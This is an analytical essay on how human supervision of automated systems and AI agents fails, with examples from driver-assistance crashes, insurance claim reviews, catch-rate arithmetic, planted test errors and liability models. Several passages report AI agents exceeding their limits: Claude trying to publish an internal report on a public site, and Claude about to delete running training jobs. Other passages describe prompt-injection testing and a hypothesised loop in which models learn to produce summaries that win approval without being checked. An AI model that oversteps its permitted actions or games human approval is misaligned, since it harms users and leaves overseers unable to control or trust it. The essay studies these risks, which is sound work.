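There is less evidence that Level 2 driving systems lead to more crashes. IIHS (2024) compared BMW and Nissan cars with and without these systems and found no convincing sign that the systems prevented crashes. Nissan Rogues with the full system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for Rogues with only automatic braking and collision warnings. But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use the system. Cars with the system were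 also more likely to have better headlights, which may account for some of the difference.

The same data don't show that Level 2 made crashes more common either. Perhaps the software prevents about as many crashes as inattention causes, or perhaps people used these older systems too rarely to affect the totals. The records don't show whether the system was on, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Police reports are also a poor measure of driver inattention. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) found that they miss at least six out of seven cases of phone use just before a crash.

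Crash investigations show how the failure happens. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night at over 70 mph, in separate crashes that killed three people. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, found that neither the drivers nor the cars had braked. The driver in San Antonio was looking at the car's touchscreen. The driver in Philadelphia was speeding, impaired and probably using a phone, so automation was only part of the cause. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries, and everyone who died was in another car.

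Confusion about who is driving can be just as dangerous. Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years when he bent down to pick up his phone and veered into oncoming traffic. He had wrongly assumed that the system was on, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. His case is hard to count in a catch rate, because the software wasn't driving and made no error for him to catch.

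### 1.2 seconds per claim

Besides boredom and habit, a supervisor may stop nothing because the company's own system makes careful review unnecessary, as happened at the health insurer Cigna. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's software let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said signing off fifty took ten seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

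At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's doctors would have spent 100 hours on 300,000 decisions over two months. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for those two months. The doctors had the power to stop a rejection and the training to judge it, but they did not know the case because they did not open the file, and the company gave them no evident reason to open it. Many patients never appeal a rejection, so uncaught errors could save Cigna money.

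The speed shows that nobody reviewed the files, but not how many rejections were wrong. A simple rule may nearly always be right about a routine test that a policy plainly doesn't cover. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payments to doctors. Patients sued the company in California in July 2023. Since January 2025, a California law has required a licensed professional to make decisions about medical necessity. Cigna's doctors were already licensed, so such a law helps only if somebody also checks that they read the file.

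### When better agents do more harm

The number of errors that get past a supervisor is

missed errors = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a month and get 1% of them wrong, and its programmers catch half of the errors. A year later the agents get only 0.3% wrong, so the company gives them ten times as much work. The programmers, who now rarely see an error, catch only one in ten of them.

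| Situation | Actions | Error rate | Errors | Catch rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, attentive programmers | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Second year, nominal supervisors | 100,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 10% | 270 |
| Second year, automated check | 100,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 89% | 33 |

The error rate has fallen by 70%, but missed errors have risen more than fivefold, mostly because agents take ten times as many actions. Ten times as many actions at 0.3 times the error rate means three times as many errors. Supervisors also catch a smaller share of those errors, which multiplies the number missed by another 1.8.

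Missed errors have fallen from 0.5% to 0.27% of actions, so each job is safer than before, and the company gets ten times as much done. If the benefits grow with the volume, the company may be willing to accept the extra damage. People outside the company who bear some of the damage and get none of the benefit have more reason to object.

The formula also shows that a nominal supervisor can't get much worse. When the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, the share of missed errors rose from 83% to 95%, an increase of only about a seventh. A fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90% would double the missed errors. Protecting a high catch rate, such as that of a careful payments reviewer, therefore matters more than protecting the catch rate of somebody who has been clicking "approve" for months.

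According to Koopman, a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because nobody relies on the second car to stop.

### The loss of skill

The supervisors discussed so far are competent but inattentive. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of agents also makes people less able to judge the agents' work. A developer who delegates coding gets less practice at reading and repairing code, and a beginner may never learn how.

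They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on signs of human approval, so if a tired supervisor approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, later versions may produce more summaries like it. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as approval counts as success even when the supervisor hasn't checked the work.

The evidence for lasting skill loss among users of AI agents is still weak. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into older automation, developers' accounts and early studies of other tasks, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Lower brain activity during an easier task doesn't necessarily mean that someone has lost a skill. The loop is a hypothesis about training, and Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it.

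They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A user can judge the page that a search engine returns, but an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan that the user may not have followed. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They seem right that adapting will be difficult, but people could also adapt by learning which few things to check.

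Bainbridge's older argument is harder to dismiss. She worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Today's senior programmers likewise learned to code before agents existed. If the worry is justified, catch rates measured now will overstate how well future supervisors catch errors, and the decline will show up only when those programmers retire.

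### Replies to the pessimists

One reply is that bad results from approval prompts are weak evidence about supervision in general. Experienced Claude Code users, for instance, interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, though nobody knows how many errors they let through.

Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan arrives once, in plain language, before any work has happened, and the user knows better than anybody whether it matches what they wanted. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a plan gives the supervisor knowledge and a real choice while they still care about the answer.

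A user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily caught an error. Many probably prefer another approach or have just thought of something to add. An agent can also depart from a good plan, and some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed without checking that the agent had followed the plan. Reviewing the plan is a good way to catch an agent's misunderstanding of the job, but it offers little protection if the agent understands the job and deletes the wrong folder while doing it. To compare plan review with command review properly, researchers would have to plant serious faults in plans as well as in commands.

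The strongest objection is that people don't need to be good at catching errors if software is better at it. Auto mode has stopped some alarming actions inside Anthropic. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude was about to delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A human might have stopped these too, but only by reading the right prompt in a long session.

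Some of the evidence that software supervisors catch errors is weaker than it looks. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but these were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, so they amount to fewer than 720 independent trials. Even without auto mode, the average success rate against the company's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode's check had almost no successful attacks left to prevent.

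Even so, there is a strong case for using software to catch obviously dangerous commands, because it doesn't tire and can read every line. People can still judge better what they intended or consented to, if they check carefully, and this is where the early classifier made most of its mistakes. It would be reasonable to have software check routine commands and ask people about the few that depend on what they meant. Newer coding agents work roughly this way, but they ask people about the commands the software blocks, not the ones it wrongly allows.

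### Planted errors

If supervisors rarely see real errors, a company can plant fake ones. Airports do this with X-ray screening, where software inserts pictures of weapons into scans of ordinary bags and records whether the screener reports them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for agents and call the planted errors canaries. A company could give supervisors who miss canaries a break, a different task or more training.

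Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting it. Most of this problem goes away if the planted request never runs and the software reveals it as a test straight afterwards. Planted requests also make errors seem more common. If one request in 2,000 is genuinely bad and the company plants one in 200, the supervisor will see a bad request eleven times as often as before.

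Planting errors has the best evidence of any remedy as a measurement, because Anthropic's experiment used 1,053 planted errors. A team of twenty could do something similar with ten planted errors per person over a month. If the team's catch rate were around 14%, the 200 results would estimate it to within about five percentage points. Ten results are too few to measure one person's catch rate well, so a manager shouldn't use them to rank the staff.

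It is unclear whether planting errors also improves attention for months. Tesla drivers learned the timing of the car's reminders within weeks, and programmers might learn to recognise the planted commands just as quickly. To prevent this, the planted errors would have to keep changing and resemble real ones, including the dull ones.

### Monitoring the supervisor

Carmakers have tried harder than software companies to make supervisors pay attention. Their alerts do change behaviour. Drivers in the Tesla study responded to a warning within about three seconds on average. But a driver can show the behaviour the car detects without paying the attention that supervision requires.

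Cameras monitor drivers better than steering sensors do, but IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that none of 14 systems met all its requirements for driver monitoring. Ford's came very close. Yet NTSB concluded that drivers of the two crashed Fords could reset the distraction timer by glancing briefly at the road. The monitoring also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight. A system can therefore meet nearly all of IIHS's requirements and still miss a common form of distraction.

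Some Tesla owners now treat beating the eye-tracking camera as a challenge. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes drivers who post videos of themselves asleep, working on a laptop or playing a video game with a controller. One boasted of beating the camera. The videos show that drivers can do this, but they aren't evidence of how many do, because drivers who watch the road have little reason to post videos of it.

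Koopman wants cars to detect inattention, help drivers stay alert, and refuse to automate for those who don't. Something similar would be easy to build for agents. The software already tracks how long a prompt was on the screen, and it could reject a three-second approval of a 200-line change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They also admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that people will change their behavior to score well on it. A programmer can make a review look longer by leaving the change on the screen without reading it.

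### Friction, rest and practice

Deliberate friction makes the supervisor think before the agent can continue. A reviewer might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between two alternatives instead of accepting one. Early evidence suggests that such steps reduce overreliance and that users dislike them, which gives companies that sell agents a reason to leave them out. Approval prompts are also friction, and they failed because there were so many of them, so a more thoughtful question would presumably fail too if it appeared fifty times a day.

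Some Level 2 systems in cars stay on while the driver steers within the lane, so the driver shares the work instead of only watching it. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners and showed them videos of traffic. Owners of cars with shared steering were more likely to say they would steer away from a truck that was crowding their lane, but the survey didn't test what they would do on the road. Most owners of the other cars also wrongly believed that their systems shared the steering, so it isn't obvious how the design could have shaped drivers' habits.

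Rotating supervisors and giving them breaks is cheap and follows directly from the research on vigilance, but judging by Anthropic's figures, it would probably achieve little on its own. If every supervisor were as fresh as the testers at the start of a session, the catch rate would rise from 5% to 17%, and missed errors would fall by about an eighth. Moving from the testers' overall catch rate to auto mode's would cut missed errors by 87%. Rest makes more sense for someone who reviews a few important changes closely, because fatigue could lower their high catch rate.

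Rotation can also preserve skill if people spend some of the time doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that idea was laughable. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Programmers could do the equivalent by writing some code without an agent. This reduces output now but improves their judgment later, and an employer whose staff change jobs every few years may not see the benefit.

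### Publishing catch rates

Buyers can compare how fast two agents work, but they usually can't compare how many errors a supervisor catches with each. If providers published catch rates, a company could see that the people it was paying to check commands stopped one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic has shown that providers can publish such figures by releasing a poor one for human review, although that figure made the product it was promoting as an alternative look better.

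A useful figure for how often supervisors catch errors would need to cover more than one easy test, with separate rates for obvious and subtle errors, for fresh and tired reviewers, and for people working on their own projects. It would also need a false-alarm rate, because a check could catch every error simply by blocking every action. Someone other than the provider should hold the test cases, as Apollo Research did with one set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. After improvements, auto mode caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed.

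There is no evidence yet that publication changes what companies do. IIHS does something similar for cars by testing and rating safeguards and naming the systems that fall short. The Ford crashes are a reason not to rely too heavily on such ratings, because a provider can raise its score on the published test without improving the supervision the test is meant to measure.

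## What could end supervised autonomy

The fifth premise is that no rival product, technical advance or rule will end supervised autonomy. If one does, it matters who pays for the agents' errors. Under full autonomy, nobody supervises the agent, and the provider or operator answers for its mistakes. Agents could also run unsupervised while the losses fall on strangers or on users who had little control over them, which might be called unaccountable autonomy.

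### What a 50% success rate leaves out

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of what AI agents can do. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of task agents complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Citing The Information, Faisal adds that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

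The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times are systematically wrong. With an error of that size, a measured horizon of 40 hours could actually be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

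METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. A week-long horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can be left alone for a week. Difficulty is based on how long the task takes skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the code would often be faster. Most of the tasks also have clear instructions and a result that software can grade, unlike most jobs.

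An agent with a 50% success rate can also be reliable on some tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If users can tell which tasks the agent always gets right, they can stop supervising those long before it is reliable in general. Otherwise, they have to check everything.

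Agents do much worse on the work companies actually give them. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents needed no human help to finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

These four numbers are enough for a rough fit of the declining-risk curve that Ord adopted. If the typical tasks take three and six hours, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 37 minutes in March to 2.3 hours in October, doubling every 3.7 months. That is almost the same pace as METR's, but from a much lower level. The fit has only two points for each month, and researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

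On the October curve, agents complete 80% of tasks that take a person about ten minutes. The author and investor Naam (2026) reaches a similar result from OpenAI's and Google's internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Faisal gives Naam's figures as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's estimates from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer.

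Naam also argues that the 80% length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. On the rough fit, it tripled between March and October, and at that rate it would take about two more years to reach eight hours. Even then, an agent would fail one in five eight-hour tasks, and someone would have to check its work to find the failures.

Progress on judgment is harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close to METR's standard, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

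The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. A project plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs a person who can work out what is missing.

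Better agents will probably end supervision for one kind of task at a time, starting with tasks whose results software can check. Today's contracts keep users responsible even when they stop watching, so greater capability alone leads to agents that act autonomously but aren't accountable for what they do.

### When the reviewer runs out of hours

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Suppose an agent does a day's work in an hour, and a careful review takes another hour. Making the agent twice as fast cuts the total from two hours to an hour and a half, but no increase in its speed can bring the total below the hour spent on review.

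Running more agents avoids the waiting but doesn't create more time for review. A person with eight hours can carefully review eight of these tasks a day, whether they start eight agents or eighty. Reviewing all eighty would leave six minutes for each. An employer that insists on careful review therefore gives up the other 72 tasks each day, which amount to 72 days of work and are worth much more than the reviewer's wage.

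OpenAI's researchers are already near this point. In October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only reviewing would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent activity. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

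How long an agent runs is a poor measure of useful work, since it can spend hours on an idea that somebody should have rejected in a minute. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though Codex helped generate important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The companies respond by having people make fewer, larger decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that is meant to work under human supervision. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

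Users may come to click through even that question without thinking, and a rival product that doesn't ask it will be faster. Competition over speed therefore also favours unaccountable autonomy, because the employer saves time without the provider having to accept any responsibility.

### Providers that pay for mistakes

A provider could instead compete by accepting responsibility for its agent's errors. Suppose again that an agent has a 0.1% chance per task of making a $10,000 error. A small customer with 100 tasks a year has almost a one in ten chance of losing at least $10,000. A provider that handles a million tasks a year expects about 1,000 errors, and if they are independent, the annual cost will usually be within about 6% of $10 million. It could charge an extra $11 per task, cover the losses and still make a profit. Cautious customers might gladly pay that, although their expected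 loss is only $10 per task.

Catalini and colleagues call this Liability-as-a-Service. They expect the value of AI companies to depend increasingly on whether they can price, insure and guarantee what agents do, because producing the work will be cheap. The provider is also better placed than the customer to prevent errors, since it can change the model.

The arithmetic fails if errors aren't independent. A million tasks a year is about 2,740 a day. If a faulty update made every task fail for one day, the provider would owe $27 million, nearly three times its expected losses for the whole year. Insurers can't reduce this risk much by spreading it across customers who all use the same model.

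Some insurance now covers AI failures, while other policies may exclude them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover from January 2026. Specialist cover could make providers more willing to accept responsibility, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to demand measured catch rates. But if users buy the insurance, they remain responsible for failures and only reduce their own financial losses.

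A company that charges per result promises much less than one that stands behind its agent's work. In 2023 Intercom, a customer-service software company, began charging 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolved. A conversation could count as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, so Intercom could charge for a wrong answer that the customer believed. When the agent visibly failed, Intercom lost its fee but did not pay for the damage.

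In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its website chatbot had given wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The ruling made the operator accountable for an agent that nobody was watching, and a 99-cent refund from a supplier would have covered very little of the payment.

Suppose a wrong answer costs somebody $200. The table compares what the provider pays under different arrangements, assuming that everybody recognises the mistake.

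| Arrangement | What the provider loses | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription with liability excluded | Nothing directly | The user or a third party |
| 99-cent fee per resolved case | 99 cents | The business that uses the agent, or its customer |
| Insurance bought by the user | Nothing directly | The user's insurer, above any excess |
| Provider accepts liability | $200, or its insurer pays | Nobody else |

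A fee per result can even discourage supervision. A provider that earns money only when the agent closes a case without human help has a reason to make the "speak to a human" button hard to find. Accountability then depends on the operator rather than the pricing.

### Medical AI without a doctor's signature

Medicine has an example of the last row in the table. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system, now called LumineticsCore, that examines photographs of the retina for a diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for the system's diagnosis when a clinic uses it as directed.

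Regulators let LumineticsCore work alone after a trial in which it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it. A company can accept responsibility for a system that misses about one in eight patients with more than mild disease if it knows the error rate and can price it. Accountable autonomy may therefore require less reliability than a customer who fears a single large loss would demand.

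But the task is unusually well suited to autonomy. The system answers one question about one kind of image. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and guidelines recommend repeat screening for many of the others, so a later test can catch a missed case. A general office agent may issue refunds and edit contracts, and no one has run a trial comparable to the 900-patient one to measure how often it gets each of those tasks right.

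Doctronic, an AI health company, accepted responsibility for a broader task under a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026. Its system can renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs such as opioids and ADHD medicines. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for the AI, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone.

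Utah's plan tests whether supervision is necessary by having reviewers check 250 renewals, and then removes the supervision. This is a practical way out of the freeze if the reviewers examine the cases properly. But even 250 correct renewals in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.2%, so the sample could easily miss a rare but serious interaction between two drugs.

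These cases show that providers will accept responsibility when customers need it and the task is narrow. A clinic without an eye specialist can't use a diagnosis unless someone takes responsibility for it. Providers of coding agents face much less pressure to accept responsibility, because millions of programmers use their code without that assurance. Competition over responsibility leads to accountable full autonomy, but perhaps only in trades where customers won't buy unless the provider accepts responsibility.

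### Code that nobody reads

Some software teams have removed the human reviewer without waiting for a provider to accept anything. In February 2026, StrongDM, which sells access-control software, described its "software factory", in which a small team had barred people from writing or reviewing code. The engineers write specifications and scenarios of what a user should be able to do, and agents write and revise the program until it meets them.

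The team keeps the scenarios outside the code so that the agent can't just write a program that passes the visible tests. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Okta so that it can run thousands of tests without touching a customer's account. People still supervise in a sense, because they decide what counts as success, but if the scenarios leave something out, nobody will see it in the code.

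Firms can also limit the damage from errors instead of catching them beforehand. Suppose a fault in a new version would cost $100,000 if every customer received it. If the firm sends the version to 1% of customers first and notices the fault before sending it to the rest, it loses about $1,000. A half-hour review that costs $30 and catches half of all faults would pay for itself if one version in 1,000 had a $100,000 fault. If the loss from each fault were only $1,000, about one version in 17 would have to be faulty for the review to pay for itself.

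Releasing a change to 1% of customers first quickly exposes a button that stops responding, because customers complain at once. It is a poor way to catch a security hole or a slow leak of personal data, which those customers may not notice. Firms that skip review may therefore have fewer visible failures while accumulating security and privacy flaws that go unnoticed for years.

Mathematics provides a mild example of releasing work first and repairing it later. OpenAI published results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. Many of the proofs had formal versions that software could check. A withdrawn manuscript also does little harm, while a sign error in a payroll system would do more.

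Someone is accountable for code that no one has read only if they have to pay when it fails. A company that runs such code for its own customers remains answerable to them, at least for losses they can trace and recover. Beyond those losses, running unread code is the most direct path to unaccountable autonomy, because a firm can do it on its own and immediately works faster.

### Fewer people who can check

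Supervised autonomy might also end because there are too few competent supervisors. Catalini and colleagues call the arrangement unstable for two reasons. In the "Missing Junior Loop", companies automate the routine work through which beginners become experts, so fewer people become qualified to supervise. In the "Codifier's Curse", existing experts turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements.

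The second can happen even if every expert expects it. A senior programmer who corrects an agent's plans all day produces examples for training a better automated reviewer. A programmer who refused would lose the job, and another expert would supply the corrections anyway.

Shortages of experienced people appear slowly. A hypothetical trade has 100 senior reviewers, four of whom retire each year, and a replacement takes eight years to train. If firms stopped hiring beginners today, those already in training would keep the number at 100 for eight years. It would then fall by four a year, reaching 60 about 18 years from now. Firms would save on wages immediately but see no shortage for the first eight years.

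Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, make the same point about professional training. Radiologists spend at least four years as residents, and American airline pilots need 1,500 hours of flight time to apply for an airline licence. If AI does the work of residents and research assistants, they lose the practice that makes them experts.

The number of senior reviewers may fall too slowly to matter when agents improve tenfold in a year. If agents surpass senior reviewers within five years, a shortage of reviewers in fifteen won't be important. Beginners may also learn faster from simulated cases than from routine work, and Catalini and colleagues expect such practice to shorten the path to mastery. They argue from a model and did not measure how many juniors have failed to become seniors.

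The shortage of junior staff matters most if AI progress stalls, because companies would then have agents that still need checking and fewer people able to check them. Scarce experts could demand higher wages, giving employers more reason either to buy work from a provider that guarantees it or to keep a cheaper supervisor who signs off on work without understanding it. The first option leads to accountable autonomy, but the second costs less, and a customer might not notice the difference.

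### Is a person still worth the wait?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, expects people and AI to work together for about another ten to twenty years, because AI improves unevenly and companies need time to build products that fit local laws and habits. He argues that a person has something to contribute as long as the person and an AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. If he is right, supervised autonomy would last long after agents had become better than most of their supervisors.

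The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that joint work between humans and AI can survive a great deal of progress, but objects that involving humans slows the work and that very few of them may be needed. If the one-hour review improves the quality of a job by 1% but doubles the time it takes, a firm with plenty of other work will leave the reviewer out. Krier's condition therefore has to include the value of the time lost.

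Their disagreement has become more urgent since then. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's models have recently improved on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier pace. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of better AI, less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that unseen bottlenecks could appear. If the extrapolation holds, ten to twenty years is far too long.

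Recent forecasters have repeatedly been too cautious about software. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model at the time of the prediction was at about five hours. A model released soon afterwards reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

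The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, expect companies to automate all work eventually. In their 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that a system that replaces a worker entirely is worth more than one that only helps, so competition will favour replacement even if helpful tools come first. Their company profits from automation, but the argument doesn't depend on that. However, it doesn't show that every job will be automated, because a buyer may value having a human teacher or a human signature for its own sake.

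### Whether competition favours control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect businesses to keep AI under control because uncontrolled systems make too many expensive mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that people would spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They count access limits and automatic shutdowns as forms of control, along with a person reviewing each action, so Claude Code's auto mode is compatible with their view.

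Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that it was unsurprising that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Epoch's results are consistent with this. Progress has been faster than a reader of the 2025 essay might have expected, but the need for people to define good work has persisted more than the need for them to approve commands.

This incentive is weak where the errors fall on people who can't sue, and Narayanan and Kapoor look to regulation for that problem.

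*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that the same commercial incentives will erode human supervision. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, spending and cooperation. If AI supplies more of these, organisations that keep people in their decisions will be slower than rivals that don't, and people who are left out will have less power to object. This can happen without any company intending it, if each one removes reviewers who delay its work.

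That would end in unaccountable autonomy on a much larger scale than in the case of a user stuck with a bill. A liability rule helps as long as a court can enforce it and an injured person can understand what went wrong. The argument is less persuasive about how fast this would happen, because laws can require humans to make decisions even where that is inefficient, and people who have lost their jobs can still vote.

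Autor and Manyika think companies should design AI tools to collaborate with experts instead of automating their work. They argue that an automation tool has to be almost flawless, while a collaboration tool only has to make an expert better. A tool built to automate a task is also bad at helping the person who must take over when it fails. Their example is Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disengaged in 2009 when ice blocked the speed sensors. The startled pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand, and they stalled the aircraft.

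A head-up display, by contrast, shows flight information in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Airlines have found that their planes have fewer costly tail strikes and tyre blowouts with these displays than with automatic landing. The equivalent for coding would be an agent that shows programmers where a change might be dangerous while they are still deciding how to make it.

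Collaboration between people and AI can improve results too. Autor and Manyika cite a study of 2,133 difficult medical cases in which doctors who reviewed AI suggestions were right on 15% to 20% more cases than the AI alone. But the study used models from 2025 or earlier, and doctors have less to add when the model is better. In another study, an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists didn't make radiologists more accurate on average, because they overruled it at the wrong times.

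Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that imperfect automation isn't a first step towards perfect automation, and that AI probably wouldn't be ready to move from one to the other for most of the next decade. Part of that forecast is already out of date for software. Approval prompts in coding agents were a step towards automated checks, just as Waymo's safety drivers were a step towards driverless taxis. The forecast holds up better for work that requires judgment.

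Their proposal would replace nominal supervision with real oversight, but it depends on companies selling tools that demand the user's attention. An agent that delivers a finished program overnight is easier to sell than one that makes its user a better programmer. Collaboration will probably survive where experts buy the tools themselves or bear the consequences of errors.
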